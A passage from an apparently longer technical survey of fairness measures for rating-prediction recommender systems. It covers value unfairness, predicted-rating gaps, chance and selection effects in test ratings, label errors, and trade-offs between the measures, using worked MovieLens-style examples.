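| The same, penalty on differences in predicted ratings | 9.887 | 0.484 | 0.549 |
| The same, penalty on differences in error | 1.667 | 0.003 | 0.818 |

Poisson factorization had one of the highest F values but the lowest divergence, while the method based on similar products had a low F and the highest divergence. Penalizing differences in predicted ratings made the lists much less like real purchases and the product rankings little better than chance. Only the error penalty did well on both measures.

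Comparing rating errors and comparing lists can lead to different conclusions because a list depends only on the order of one person's predictions. If a model predicted half a star too much for every product a large customer might buy, F would rise, but every customer's list would stay the same. The method based on similar products may have the opposite problem. If it predicts 5 stars for a few products with hardly any ratings, those products could fill most of the lists but barely affect F, which covers only products that customers bought and rated.

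Equal distributions of predicted ratings do not guarantee balanced lists either. Zhu, Wang and Caverlee (2021), in *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning*, illustrate this with two groups of items whose predicted scores have the same distribution but which get unequal shares of the recommendations. A smaller example has one film in each group and recommends the film with the higher prediction:

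| | Film A | Film B | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| User 2 | 3 | 2 | A |
| User 3 | 4 | 3 | A |
| User 4 | 1 | 4 | B |

Both films have predicted ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the predicted-rating gap and the KS distance are zero. Film A still gets three of the four recommendations.

Zhu and colleagues therefore use two measures of the lists themselves. One compares how likely items from each group are to appear in a list, and the other makes the same comparison using only items that the user liked. For a model trained on which films people had rated, a science fiction film was 3.7 times as likely as a horror film to appear in a MovieLens user's top five. Among films that the user went on to rate, the ratio was 1.8, so much of the first difference reflects what people watch.

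The divergence used by Wan and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. Its reference is real purchases, which may already reflect the marketing. A system that reproduced those purchases exactly would score zero even if women avoided some products only because of the pictures. Wan and colleagues accept this because they aim to keep a recommender from making the imbalance worse.

### Later studies of segments

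Research on segments has since turned to recommendation lists. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation*, trained a model on children's and horror films from MovieLens 1M. They measured recall, which is the share of the films a user went on to rate that appeared in the user's top 20:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Children's films | 0.5215 | 0.4669 |
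| Horror films | 0.4125 | 0.4814 |
| Both genres together | 0.5070 | 0.5018 |

Overall recall is almost equal for women and men, but women who like horror and men who like children's films get worse recommendations. Methods that equalize quality between users or between items did not solve this. A method for item fairness improved recall for horror, but it helped men about as much as women, even though men's recall was already higher.

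Kheya and colleagues found a similar pattern in what models recommend. Four models had nearly the same precision for women and men, so similar shares of the films recommended to each group were relevant, but all four recommended more romances to women and more action films to men. Kheya and colleagues add up the differences in genre shares between the two groups and penalize the total during training. This penalty ignores whether people like the films, so it can count a real difference in taste as unfairness.

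Taturyan and colleagues simulated a job site where women and men had the same true interests, but the data omitted some of women's interest in managerial jobs and some of men's interest in administrative ones. The overall gap in recommendation quality between women and men stayed close to zero, but women got worse recommendations for managerial jobs and men got worse ones for administrative jobs. Closing the gaps in each job category made recommendations worse for both groups, because the lists had to become more random.

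They also compared three ways of reducing such gaps on six MovieLens genres. Kheya and colleagues' method closed the gender gaps in romance and children's films by making recommendations worse for women, halving the quality of women's romance recommendations. Wang and colleagues' method improved horror recommendations by 51% but widened the gender gap in that genre. Taturyan and colleagues' method sets a target quality for each genre, so that closing a gap cannot lower quality too far. It narrowed the gap in every genre and changed each genre's quality by less than 10%.

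In their framework, equal quality within every category guarantees equal quality overall, because a user's total is the sum over the categories. Average rating errors lack this property. Suppose a model overestimates every horror film by half a star and predicts romances perfectly, for women and men alike. If 20% of the women's ratings and 80% of the men's are for horror films, the average error is +0.1 stars for women and +0.4 for men. The groups' average errors differ by 0.3 stars, although their errors are identical in each genre.

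## How the test ratings distort a measured gap

A measured gap can differ from the true one even when it is calculated correctly. Most films have few test ratings, and those ratings come from people who chose to give them. The same person might give a different score next month, and their "woman" or "man" label may be wrong. Collecting more ratings of the same kind solves only the problem of having too few.

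### The gap that chance produces

Suppose a model treats women and men alike. Its errors on a film average zero in both groups and have the same standard deviation, σ. The women's average error in the test ratings will still rarely be exactly zero, because only a few women rated the film. An average of $n_1$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/n_1$, so the difference between the averages of $n_1$ women and $n_2$ men has variance

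$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)$$

Value unfairness drops the sign of this difference. The difference roughly follows a normal distribution around zero, and the average size of such a quantity is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The chance gap on one film is therefore

$$0.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}}$$

With σ = 0.9, which is typical of film ratings, it comes to:

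| Women's test ratings | Men's test ratings | Chance gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.06 |

Averaging over a thousand films makes the score more stable but does not remove the chance gap. Each film contributes zero or a positive amount, so the contributions cannot cancel out.

Yao and Huang reported a value unfairness of 0.234 on MovieLens for ordinary matrix factorization. They do not say how many women and men remained after their selection, what share of the ratings they held back for testing, or how many test ratings each film had from each group. Their genre figures allow a rough estimate. If women made up 28.3% of the remaining users, the average film had about 100 ratings from women and 325 from men. A test set with a fifth of those ratings would have 20 from women and 65 from men for the average film. The gap expected by chance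 would then be 0.19, taking the model's RMSE of 0.94 as σ.

The actual chance gap would be higher, because some films have far fewer ratings than the average. If half the films had test ratings from 5 women and 16 men, and the other half from 35 women and 114 men, the averages would still be 20 and 65, but the chance gap would rise to 0.26. Chance alone could therefore explain the whole 0.234. If Yao and Huang instead held back half the ratings, the same calculations give chance gaps of 0.12 and 0.17, which would leave room for a real difference. Farnadi and colleagues measured 0.395 for the same method, which is the gap chance would produce with about 5 women and 13 men per film.

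Yao and Huang report a margin of ±0.006 on their score, based on five random splits of the data. The small margin shows that the score is repeatable, but each split has about the same chance gap, so the margin doesn't show how much of the score is due to chance. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves, because models tested on the same ratings share much of the same random variation.

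Subtracting the chance gap from the score does not give the true gap. If each film has 20 ratings from one group and 50 from the other, a true gap of 0.1 stars on every film would raise the expected score only from 0.19 to 0.21. Subtraction would then leave about 0.02, a fifth of the true gap.

Chance has much less effect on gaps that pool all test ratings. In the test by Rastegarpanah and colleagues, the standard deviation of MSE between users was about 0.33. With that spread and the 1,709 women and 4,331 men in MovieLens 1M, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.008 in average MSE. Boratto and colleagues' results imply an MSE gap of about 0.056, which is far too large for chance to explain.

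### Testing a gap against chance

Rampisela points out that a single score is hard to interpret for many fairness measures because nobody knows how their scores are distributed. For value unfairness, anyone with the test ratings can shuffle the group labels to see what gap chance would produce. Film A from the earlier table had errors of −1 and 0 for two women and +1 and 0 for two men, which gave a value unfairness of 1.0. Of the six ways to label two of these four people as women, four give a gap of 1 and two give a gap of 0. The average is 0.67, so a gap of 1 on this film is unremarkable.

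For a whole data set, a computer shuffles the labels about a thousand times and recalculates the score each time. The average of these scores estimates the chance gap. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, which is the probability of a score that high if the labels made no difference.

There are two ways to shuffle gender labels to estimate the gap expected by chance. Shuffling them between users keeps each person's errors together, which matters because a person's errors tend to be similar. But it also changes how many women have rated each film. If few women rate science fiction, the shuffled data will contain more "women" rating it than the real data do, and the estimated chance gap for those films will be too small. Shuffling labels among the people who rated each film preserves the number of women per film but treats one person's ratings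 as independent.

Shuffling shows whether there is a difference, but not how large it is. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six ways of summarizing the differences between groups, including the range and the variance, and found in simulations that all six overstate the true differences. A model can look especially unfair on attributes with many small groups. For example, if 5,000 people are split evenly into 15 age groups or 40 language groups, the model will seem less fair by language even if the true differences are the same.

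Their remedy uses the variance, because its bias has a simple formula. The observed variance between groups is, on average, the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' scores, so one subtracts an estimate of the second part. For two groups on one film, this amounts to

$$(a-b)^2-\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}-\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the average signed errors and $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are the variances of the errors within each group. For film A, the variances are both 0.5, so the corrected squared gap is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. The result for a single film can be negative, so it makes sense to average over films before replacing a negative total with zero. Each film also needs at least two ratings from each group.

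The bootstrap, the usual way to get a margin of error, works badly for gaps. It draws a new sample from the test data with replacement, recalculates the score, repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The original sample already contains random variation, and resampling adds about as much again. For a fair model with 20 and 50 ratings per film, the measured value unfairness would be about 0.19, but the bootstrap scores would average about 0.27. The interval would lie even further from the true value of zero than the original score does.

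Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers of variation, which they call double correction. They simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true variance:

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, no true differences | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, no true differences | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
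| Equal sizes, true differences | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, true differences | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They also trained a model to predict from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Without correction, the intervals indicated that the model's ability to identify high earners differed between age groups and between racial groups. With double correction, the intervals for these differences included zero. The oldest of the eight age groups made up only 0.1% of the test data, about 15 people.

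### Ratings from people who chose to rate

Chance gaps shrink as ratings accumulate. The distortion from ratings that are missing not at random does not. Suppose half of 100 women would give a film 4 stars and half would give it 2, and the women who like it are more likely to rate it:

| | Women | Share who rate | Ratings | Error if the model predicts 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would give 4 stars | 50 | 80% | 40 | −0.4 |
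| Would give 2 stars | 50 | 20% | 10 | +1.6 |

The average of the 50 ratings is 3.6, but the average opinion of all 100 women is 3.0. Suppose a random sample of men rate the film and their average is also 3.0. A model that predicts 3.6 for women and 3.0 for men has an average error of zero for both groups in the test ratings, so its measured value unfairness is zero. Over everyone, it overestimates women's ratings by 0.6 and doesn't overestimate men's, so its true value unfairness is 0.6. A model is quite likely to make these predictions, because its training ratings are skewed in the same way.

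Groups can also differ in how likely their members are to rate anything. *A Statistical Measure of a Population's Propensity to Engage* estimated in 2006 that men made up 74% of people rating films online but only 49% of US moviegoers. The women who did rate may not have been typical of female moviegoers.

If one knows how likely each rating was to be observed, one can undo the selection. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, divide each observed error by that probability, $P_k$, and then by the number of people $N$, including those who gave no rating:

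$$\frac1N\sum_{k\ \text{observed}}\frac{e_k}{P_k}$$

In the example, each of the 40 women who gave 4 stars counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 women, and each of the 10 who gave 2 stars counts as 5. The average error is then (−0.4 × 50 + 1.6 × 50) / 100 = 0.6, which is the true value.

Schnabel and colleagues tested reweighting on 100,000 MovieLens ratings. They used a model to fill in the whole grid of users and films, treated the result as the truth, and revealed 5% of it, with a 1-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a 4- or 5-star rating. They then compared two sets of predictions, one with some true 1s changed to 5s and the other with the same number of true 4s changed to 5s. The first set had a true MAE of 0.102 and the second 0.026. An ordinary average over the revealed ratings reversed the order, giving 0.011 and 0.173, because so few 1s were revealed. Reweighting recovered both true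 values almost exactly.

Weighting makes the estimate more variable, because a few people carry most of the weight. If 12 rather than 10 of the women who dislike the film happened to rate it, the estimated error would rise from 0.6 to 0.76. Dividing by the sum of the weights (110) instead of the number of women (100) reduces this to 0.69.

A harder problem is that nobody knows the probabilities on most sites. Using 60% and 40% in the example instead of 80% and 20% gives an average error of about 0.15 after dividing by the sum of the weights, which is better than zero but far from 0.6. Schnabel and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the probabilities. One predicts whether a rating exists from known characteristics of users and items, which works only if those characteristics explain the selection. If nothing recorded about the women distinguishes those who like the film, each gets a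 probability of 50% and the reweighting changes nothing.

The other method uses the ratings themselves. The probability that someone who would give a film $r$ stars has rated it is

$$\frac{(\text{share of observed ratings that are } r)\times(\text{share of people who rate})}{\text{share of everyone's opinions that are } r}$$

For 4 stars in the example, this is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8. The denominator includes the opinions of people who gave no rating, so estimating it requires a sample in which people rated items chosen at random. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues more broadly that knowing which fairness quantities can be recovered from the remaining data requires first modeling why data are missing.

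A comparison between groups also requires estimating the probabilities separately for each group. Suppose 100 men have the same opinions as the women, and half of the men with each opinion rate the film. Combining women and men gives probabilities of 65% for 4 stars and 35% for 2 stars, which are wrong for both groups. The average errors are then +0.23 for the women and +0.30 for the men. The gap is 0.07 instead of 0.6, and the model appears to overestimate the men's ratings more.

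Researchers commonly use two data sets with randomly assigned items, and Schnabel and colleagues used both. In Yahoo! R3, 5,400 people each rated 10 randomly chosen songs, in addition to songs they and others had chosen themselves. On the random songs, ordinary matrix factorization had an MSE of 1.891, compared with 0.989 for a version trained with reweighting. Schnabel and colleagues collected the other data set, Coat, by asking 290 online workers to look for a coat they would like to buy, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random. Coat records the workers' gender and age group, so researchers can use it to compare groups.

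However, the random part of Coat contains only 4,640 ratings of 300 coats, about 15 per coat. If half come from women, chance alone produces a value unfairness of about 0.4. Using these ratings to solve the selection problem makes the chance problem worse. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that random ratings are expensive and therefore few, and that recent methods use them to correct probabilities estimated from ordinary ratings. *StableDR* (2022) discusses the doubly robust estimator, which combines estimated probabilities with an estimated error for every empty cell. The estimator is right on average if either the probabilities or the estimated errors are correct.

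Another option is to ask people about films they have not rated. Smucker and Chamani (2025), in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, had 51 MovieLens members judge an average of 670 recommended films each, including unseen films and films they had seen but never rated. The participants were enthusiasts who had rated 1,425 films on average, compared with 191 for a random sample of other users, and they gave lower scores, averaging 3.2 compared with 3.7. Only 10 of the 51 did not identify as men, so the data are of little use for comparing genders. Chen and colleagues report that when MovieLens asked all its members to guess their ratings of unseen films, 98.8% of the 3 million prompts went unanswered. Those who replied were therefore also a selected group.

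### Ratings that change from day to day

Even a rating from someone picked at random is an imperfect record of what that person thinks. Matrix factorization already represents the film's appeal and the user's generosity and taste. Chen and colleagues add the noise of the occasion, such as the viewer's mood or company, which no prediction made beforehand can include.

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of one star, and when people rate the same films twice, their two ratings have a correlation of 0.84. The noise variance is then 0.16, so even a perfect predictor would have an RMSE of 0.4. For a model with an RMSE of 0.9, noise would account for about a fifth of the squared error. Repeated ratings can understate the noise, since people may remember their earlier score.

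Researchers call the lowest achievable RMSE the magic barrier. *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) defines it as the square root of the average noise variance and estimates it from 306 users of the film site Moviepilot, who gave 6,299 new ratings of films they had already rated. For two ratings of the same film, the paper's formula divides the sum of squared deviations from the mean by 2, but an unbiased estimate would divide it by 1. Someone who gives 4 stars and then 3 therefore adds 0.25 to the noise variance instead of 0.5. This makes the estimated barrier too low by a factor of about 1.4.

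Noise averages out over many ratings, so it has little effect on the average signed error, although it increases the gap expected by chance. It does not average out in MSE or RMSE. Suppose a model's avoidable squared error is 0.6 for both women and men, but the noise variance is 0.25 for women and 0.09 for men. The RMSEs are then 0.92 and 0.83. This gap of 0.09 comes entirely from noise, and reducing the avoidable error equally for both groups would not close it.

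Said and Bellogín show that the barrier differs between users. They measured how consistently each user rated films with the same features, such as genre, and found that more consistent users had lower barriers (a correlation as strong as −0.43). A model trained on all users also predicted the consistent users' ratings better. Part of this is probably unrelated to noise, because someone who gives nearly every film the same score is easy to predict. They did not compare women with men or older people with younger ones, so their results don't show whether noise contributes to the gender gap on MovieLens.

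The barrier is itself uncertain. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) reports an experiment in which people rated film trailers several times. Only 35% always gave a trailer the same score, about half used two different scores, and 15% used three or more. The RMSE of the same predictor therefore changed from one round of ratings to the next. A small error gap might also change if everyone rated the films again.

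People also use the scale differently. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) found that a rating of a song depended more on who gave it than on the song. A model can adjust for generous raters with the user offset, but some people use more of the scale than others. Suppose a woman gives three films 1, 3 and 5 stars, and a man gives them 2, 3 and 4. If the model predicts 2, 3 and 4 for her and 2.5, 3 and 3.5 for him, it ranks the films correctly for both and captures half of the spread in each person's ratings. Her RMSE is still twice his, 0.82 against 0.41. Dividing each RMSE by the standard deviation of that person's ratings gives 0.5 for both. If one group's ratings are more spread out, the error gap is worth reporting both with and without this division.

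The model being tested can also change the ratings. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which showing people a predicted rating moved their own rating toward it. Suppose a site shows women a prediction of 3 stars for a film they would otherwise give 4, and this moves their ratings a fifth of the way, to 3.8. The measured underestimate is then 0.8 instead of 1, so the site's error looks smaller than it is.

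### Wrong or missing group labels

All group measures require group labels for users. These labels may be binary and self-reported, as in MovieLens 1M, or inferred, as in Wan and colleagues' data on Amazon customers.

Random labeling mistakes make gaps look smaller. Let $p$ be the share of men among the people labeled as women, and $q$ the share of women among the people labeled as men. If the mistakes are unrelated to the prediction errors, each labeled group's average error is a mixture of the two true averages, $a$ and $b$, and the measured difference is

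$$(1-p-q)(a-b)$$

Label errors shrink the measured gap more when one group is small. Suppose 10% of the labels in MovieLens 1M are wrong, for both women and men. Because there are many more men, 22% of the people labeled as women would be men, while only 4% of those labeled as men would be women. The factor is then 0.74, so a true gap of 0.5 stars would appear as 0.37. The chance gap hardly changes, so the real difference is also harder to detect. If $p$ and $q$ are known from checking a sample of labels, dividing the measured gap by the factor corrects it but also magnifies its random variation.

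Gender-labeling mistakes that are related to taste can create a gap where none exists. In the earlier physics example, the model's errors were +0.6 for the eight women who dislike physics and −2.4 for the two who love it. They were −0.6 for the eight men who love it and +2.4 for the two who dislike it. The average error is zero for both sexes. Suppose software infers gender from the courses people like, and labels the two women who love physics as men and the two men who dislike it as women. The average errors become +0.96 for "women" and −0.96 for "men", a value unfairness of 1.92. The model's largest errors are for people whose tastes are unusual for their sex, and the mislabeling makes these errors look like a difference between the sexes.

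Some software estimates the probability that each person belongs to a group instead of assigning them a label. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that using these probabilities as weights gives a biased gap unless the probabilities are accurate. It derives a formula for the bias, which researchers can use to report a plausible range for the gap.

Other people have no label at all. In the 2006 data on online film ratings, 85% of raters listed their gender but only 34% listed their age, so a measured age gap would cover a minority of raters, who may differ from the rest. When nobody in the data has a label, we can still calculate limits on the unfairness. If we know only that two of the four people who rated film A are women, the film's value unfairness must be either 0 or 1, depending on which two they are. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) does this on a larger scale by combining data sets that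 each contain part of the information, finding every joint distribution that fits them all, and reporting the range of fairness scores those distributions allow.

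## Why the measures rank the same models differently

Better test data would not make the measures agree. Suppose a site has only two women, two men and two films, and all four people have rated both films, so no ratings are missing. The women give film A 5 and 4 stars, the men both give it 3.5, and everyone gives film B 3.5. Four models predict these ratings:

| | Women, film A | Men, film A | Everyone, film B |
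|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ratings | 5 and 4 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Model 1: each group's true average | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Model 2: the film's average for everyone | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Model 3: model 1 minus one star | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Model 4: model 1 with a lower prediction for women on film A | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Their scores on each measure are:

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
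|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value unfairness | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Absolute unfairness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Underestimation unfairness | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Overestimation unfairness | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted-rating gap | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| KS distance | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RMSE gap | 0.354 | 0.146 | 0.061 | 0.381 |
| MSE gap | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.145 |
| MAE gap | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
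| F-statistic (four segments) | 0 | 2.67 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Women's RMSE | 0.354 | 0.500 | 1.061 | 0.381 |
| Men's RMSE | 0 | 0.354 | 1.000 | 0 |

### Where the rankings reverse

Value unfairness and the predicted-rating gap rank Models 1 and 2 in opposite orders. The women like film A one star more than the men do. Model 1 predicts that difference, so its errors average zero for both groups, but its average prediction is 4.0 for women and 3.5 for men. Model 2 ignores the difference and has the same average prediction for both groups, but it underestimates the women's ratings of film A by half a star and overestimates the men's by as much.

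Absolute unfairness is zero for model 2 because both groups' average errors on film A are the same size. Model 4 is the only model with a positive score, although it predicts better than model 2 for both women and men. Its average error on film A is 0.2 stars for the women and zero for the men, and the measure depends only on that difference.

The MSE gap is 0.125 for three very different models. The women's two ratings of film A are each half a star from their average, which adds 0.125 to the women's MSE over the two films, while the men's ratings don't vary. Model 2 adds another 0.125 to each group's MSE, and model 3 adds 1 to each, so the gap stays the same.

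Model 3 has the smallest RMSE gap because its errors are large. The RMSE gap equals the MSE gap divided by the sum of the two groups' RMSEs, which gives 0.125 / 0.354 = 0.354 for model 1 and 0.125 / 2.061 = 0.061 for model 3. Making every prediction two stars too low instead of one would reduce the RMSE gap further, to 0.031. This levelling down would not change the MSE gap.

Model 3 also does at least as well as model 1 on every measure that compares the groups. Someone who chose between them on fairness scores alone could pick model 3, whose predictions are a star too low for everyone. Only the groups' own errors, in the last two rows, show that model 1 is better for both women and men.

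### Why value unfairness and the predicted-rating gap conflict

In the table, value unfairness and the predicted-rating gap add up to 0.5 for every model, the smallest sum any model can achieve on these ratings.

To see why, suppose that film $j$ has the same weight $w_j$ in the women's averages as in the men's, and that the weights add up to 1. Let $\delta$ be the women's average actual rating minus the men's, and $g$ the same difference for predicted ratings. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the women's and men's average signed errors on film $j$. As before, the difference in predictions is the difference in actual ratings plus the difference in errors:

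$$g = \delta + \sum_j w_j(a_j-b_j)$$

Rearranging this to isolate $\delta$, and using the fact that the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, gives

$$|\delta| \le |g| + \sum_j w_j|a_j-b_j|$$

Here $|g|$ is the predicted-rating gap. The last term is a weighted version of value unfairness, and it equals value unfairness when all $n$ films have the weight $1/n$.

In the example, $\delta$ is 0.5, because the women's ratings average 4.0 and the men's 3.5. A model that is right on average about both groups must have a predicted-rating gap of 0.5. Each 0.1 reduction in that gap adds at least 0.1 to value unfairness, as model 4 illustrates.

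A model can do worse than this minimum. If it predicted 3.0 for the women on film A and otherwise matched model 1, the women's average prediction would fall below the men's. The predicted-rating gap would be 0.25 and value unfairness 0.75, for a total of 1.0.

The bound matters most when groups' average ratings differ a lot. Across the five MovieLens genres, women's ratings average only about 0.06 stars more than men's. The value unfairness and predicted-rating gap that Yao and Huang measured for ordinary matrix factorization add up to 0.27, so both scores could fall considerably before reaching the bound, although some of the 0.27 is due to chance.

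Absolute unfairness does not conflict with the predicted-rating gap in this way. If a model predicts the midpoint between women's and men's average ratings for each film, as model 2 does, both scores are zero, however much the groups disagree.

Value unfairness can conflict with the MSE gap, however. If value unfairness is zero, the groups have the same average error on every film. With equal film weights, any remaining MSE gap comes from differences in how much each group's errors vary. In the example, a model could close this gap by learning which of the two women likes film A more, or by predicting 4 for one man and 3 for the other, although both gave the film 3.5. Value unfairness would remain zero either way, but the second change would make the men's predictions worse without improving the women's.

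### When the groups rate different films

The bound on value unfairness and the predicted-rating gap can fail if women and men rate different films. In the earlier example, everyone gives one film 4 stars and another 3, but most women rate the first and most men rate the second, so $\delta$ is 0.6.

A model that predicts 3.5 for both films has a predicted-rating gap of zero. It also has zero value unfairness, because it underestimates the better film and overestimates the other by the same amounts for both groups. If $w_j$ is film $j$'s share of the women's ratings and $v_j$ its share of the men's, the bound needs another term:

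$$|\delta| \le |g| + \sum_j w_j|a_j-b_j| + \Big|\sum_j (w_j-v_j)b_j\Big|$$

The new term is the effect of errors on films that one group rates more often than the other. In this example it is 0.6, which accounts for the whole difference in actual ratings between the groups. The model avoids the conflict by predicting the same rating for both films, so every prediction is off by half a star.

A different bound holds whatever films people rate. The average signed error of a group can never be larger than its MAE, so

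$$|\delta| \le |g| + \text{MAE}_{\text{women}} + \text{MAE}_{\text{men}}$$

If a model closes the predicted-rating gap completely, the two groups' MAEs must add up to at least $|\delta|$. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves this for models whose predictions have the same distribution in both groups. Model 2 meets the bound exactly, with an MAE of 0.25 for both women and men.

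Zhao's general theorem also covers group differences beyond the average rating. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's ratings would have to move to match the other's distribution. For MAE, this distance is the area between the two cumulative curves. For RMSE, it is the square root of the average squared movement. In the example, the RMSE version gives a minimum of 0.791 for the sum of the two groups' errors. Model 2's RMSEs of 0.500 and 0.354 add up to 0.854, slightly above this minimum.

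Zhao warns that equalizing predictions can make them less accurate for a minority without much effect on overall accuracy. Suppose women supply 10% of the ratings, and every woman rates each film half a star higher than every man. If a model predicts the men's rating for everyone, both groups get the same predictions, but the error is zero for men and half a star for women. The overall MAE is only 0.05.

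### How this compares with other impossibility results

The best-known impossibility result in algorithmic fairness concerns classifiers, which make yes-or-no decisions. If a classifier makes mistakes and the groups have different base rates (the share of a group for whom "yes" is the right answer), it cannot equalize three common error measures across groups at once. *Fairness and Discrimination in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) calls this the Chouldechova-Kleinberg theorem, after two papers from 2017.

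Suppose a bank is deciding on loans for two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 would repay, and in the second 20 would. The bank approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay, and 80% of the approved applicants in each group do repay. In the first group, it approves 40 people who would repay and 10 who would not. In the second, it approves 16 and 4. The bank has approved 10 of the 50 people who would default in the first group (20%), but only 4 of 80 in the second (5%). Because the groups repay at different rates, making the first two percentages equal across the groups has made the share of defaulters approved unequal.

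Both this theorem and the rating bound depend on a difference between the groups, in base rates for the theorem and in average ratings for the bound. The theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, because its error rates are zero for every group, but a perfect rating predictor still has a predicted-rating gap of $|\delta|$. This is because the theorem compares three kinds of error, while the rating bound relates errors to the predicted-rating gap, which is calculated without the actual ratings.

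The conflict also disappears if the groups are really the same and the data are distorted, as the case for parity assumes. Ekstrand and colleagues call this the "we're all equal" assumption, a name introduced by a team led by Sorelle Friedler. Suppose the women's true opinion of film A averages 3.5, and some flaw in the site has pushed their ratings up by a star. A model that predicts 3.5 for everyone is right on average about both groups, so its true value unfairness is zero. Its measured value unfairness is still 0.5, because the test ratings contain the flaw.

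No theorem prevents two groups from having equal error, but equal error can be worthless. A model that predicts 4.125 for every person and film in the example has an RMSE of 0.625 for both women and men. The RMSE and MSE gaps are then zero, but both groups get worse predictions than from models 1, 2 or 4. *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021) notes a related case in which two groups' ratings have the same average and the same average square. Any model that predicts one constant for everyone then has the same MSE for both groups.

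Chi and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the MSE gap. The limit is the sum of two terms, one for the difference between the groups' rating distributions and one for how differently the model treats women and men who gave the same rating. The second term would reveal the problem in the physics course example. But the limit is too loose to be much use for estimating the size of the gap. In the four-person example, with the scale recentred to run from −2 to 2, the first term alone is 16, the largest squared error possible, while the actual MSE gap is between 0.125 and 0.145 for all four models.

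How much accuracy a model loses by narrowing the predicted-rating gap also depends on how it narrows the gap. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) describes the best trade-off between the gap and squared error as a path along which both groups' predictions move toward a common distribution. In the example, the path runs from model 1 to model 2. Halfway along it, the model predicts 4.25 for the women and 3.75 for the men on film A. This halves the gap and raises the overall MSE by 0.031, compared with 0.125 for closing the gap completely. Lowering only the women's prediction, to 4.0, would also halve the gap but would raise the MSE twice as much as moving both predictions.

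The groups share the change equally here because they are the same size. If women supplied a quarter of the ratings, the single prediction for film A that minimized squared error would be 3.75, which is 0.75 below the women's average but only 0.25 above the men's.

### Choosing a measure for a particular harm

No model can do well on every measure, so someone has to decide which ones matter. Ekstrand and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and choosing a measure only after identifying who experiences the unfairness, how it affects them and how to determine that it has occurred. They describe a wider shift in the field from pursuing fairness as a possibly universal goal to addressing specific harms.

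The pairings that the measures' names suggest need checking. Suppose the site recommends every film with a predicted rating of 4 or more, and people enjoy the films they would rate 4 or more.

**Who misses items they would like?** Underestimation unfairness can give the wrong answer to this question, although it seems to fit. Models 1 and 4 recommend film A to the women, who enjoy it, and not to the men. Model 3 recommends nothing, so the women miss film A, while the men miss nothing they would have enjoyed. Yet model 3 has an underestimation unfairness of zero, because it underestimates the men's ratings as much as the women's, while model 4 scores 0.1. A better measure for this site, which follows Hardt and colleagues' rule, is the share of the films each group would enjoy whose predicted ratings fall below the cutoff.

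Model 2 wastes the men's time by recommending film A, which they would give only 3.5 stars. Overestimation unfairness detects this: it is 0.25 for model 2 and zero for the others. However, it also counts a film with a predicted rating of 2.5 and a true rating of 1.5, which the site would never recommend. Counting only predictions above the cutoff would avoid this.

Finding out who gets worse service requires each group's error as well as the gap between groups. Ekstrand and colleagues advise caution about training methods that only shrink the gap, because one user's good recommendations are not usually the reason another's are bad. They suggest finding the cause and directing engineering work to it. Their example is a 2017 study in which a search engine satisfied older users better than younger ones. The difference almost vanished when the researchers compared queries of similar difficulty.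 This did not make the difference acceptable, but it showed which queries needed work.

Explaining differences away like this has a limit. Ekstrand and colleagues note that one could compare documentary fans only with each other and call it fair that they all get poor recommendations, which stretches the idea of fairness.

Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of a recommender that offers someone "guy" films because of a few films he has watched. The predicted-rating gap can't distinguish this kind of stereotyping from a real difference in taste, and value unfairness can't distinguish exaggerating a difference from erasing it. If a model predicted 5 for the women and 3 for the men on film A, it would double the real difference of one star, but its value unfairness would be 0.5, the same as for model 2, which removes the difference. Subtracting the actual difference from the predicted one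 gives +1 for the exaggeration and −1 for model 2.

That comparison still doesn't account for people whose ratings differ from their group's. Model 1 predicts 4.5 for both women on film A, although one gave it 5 and the other 4. Comparing predictions for women and men who gave the same rating would help, but it needs far more data.

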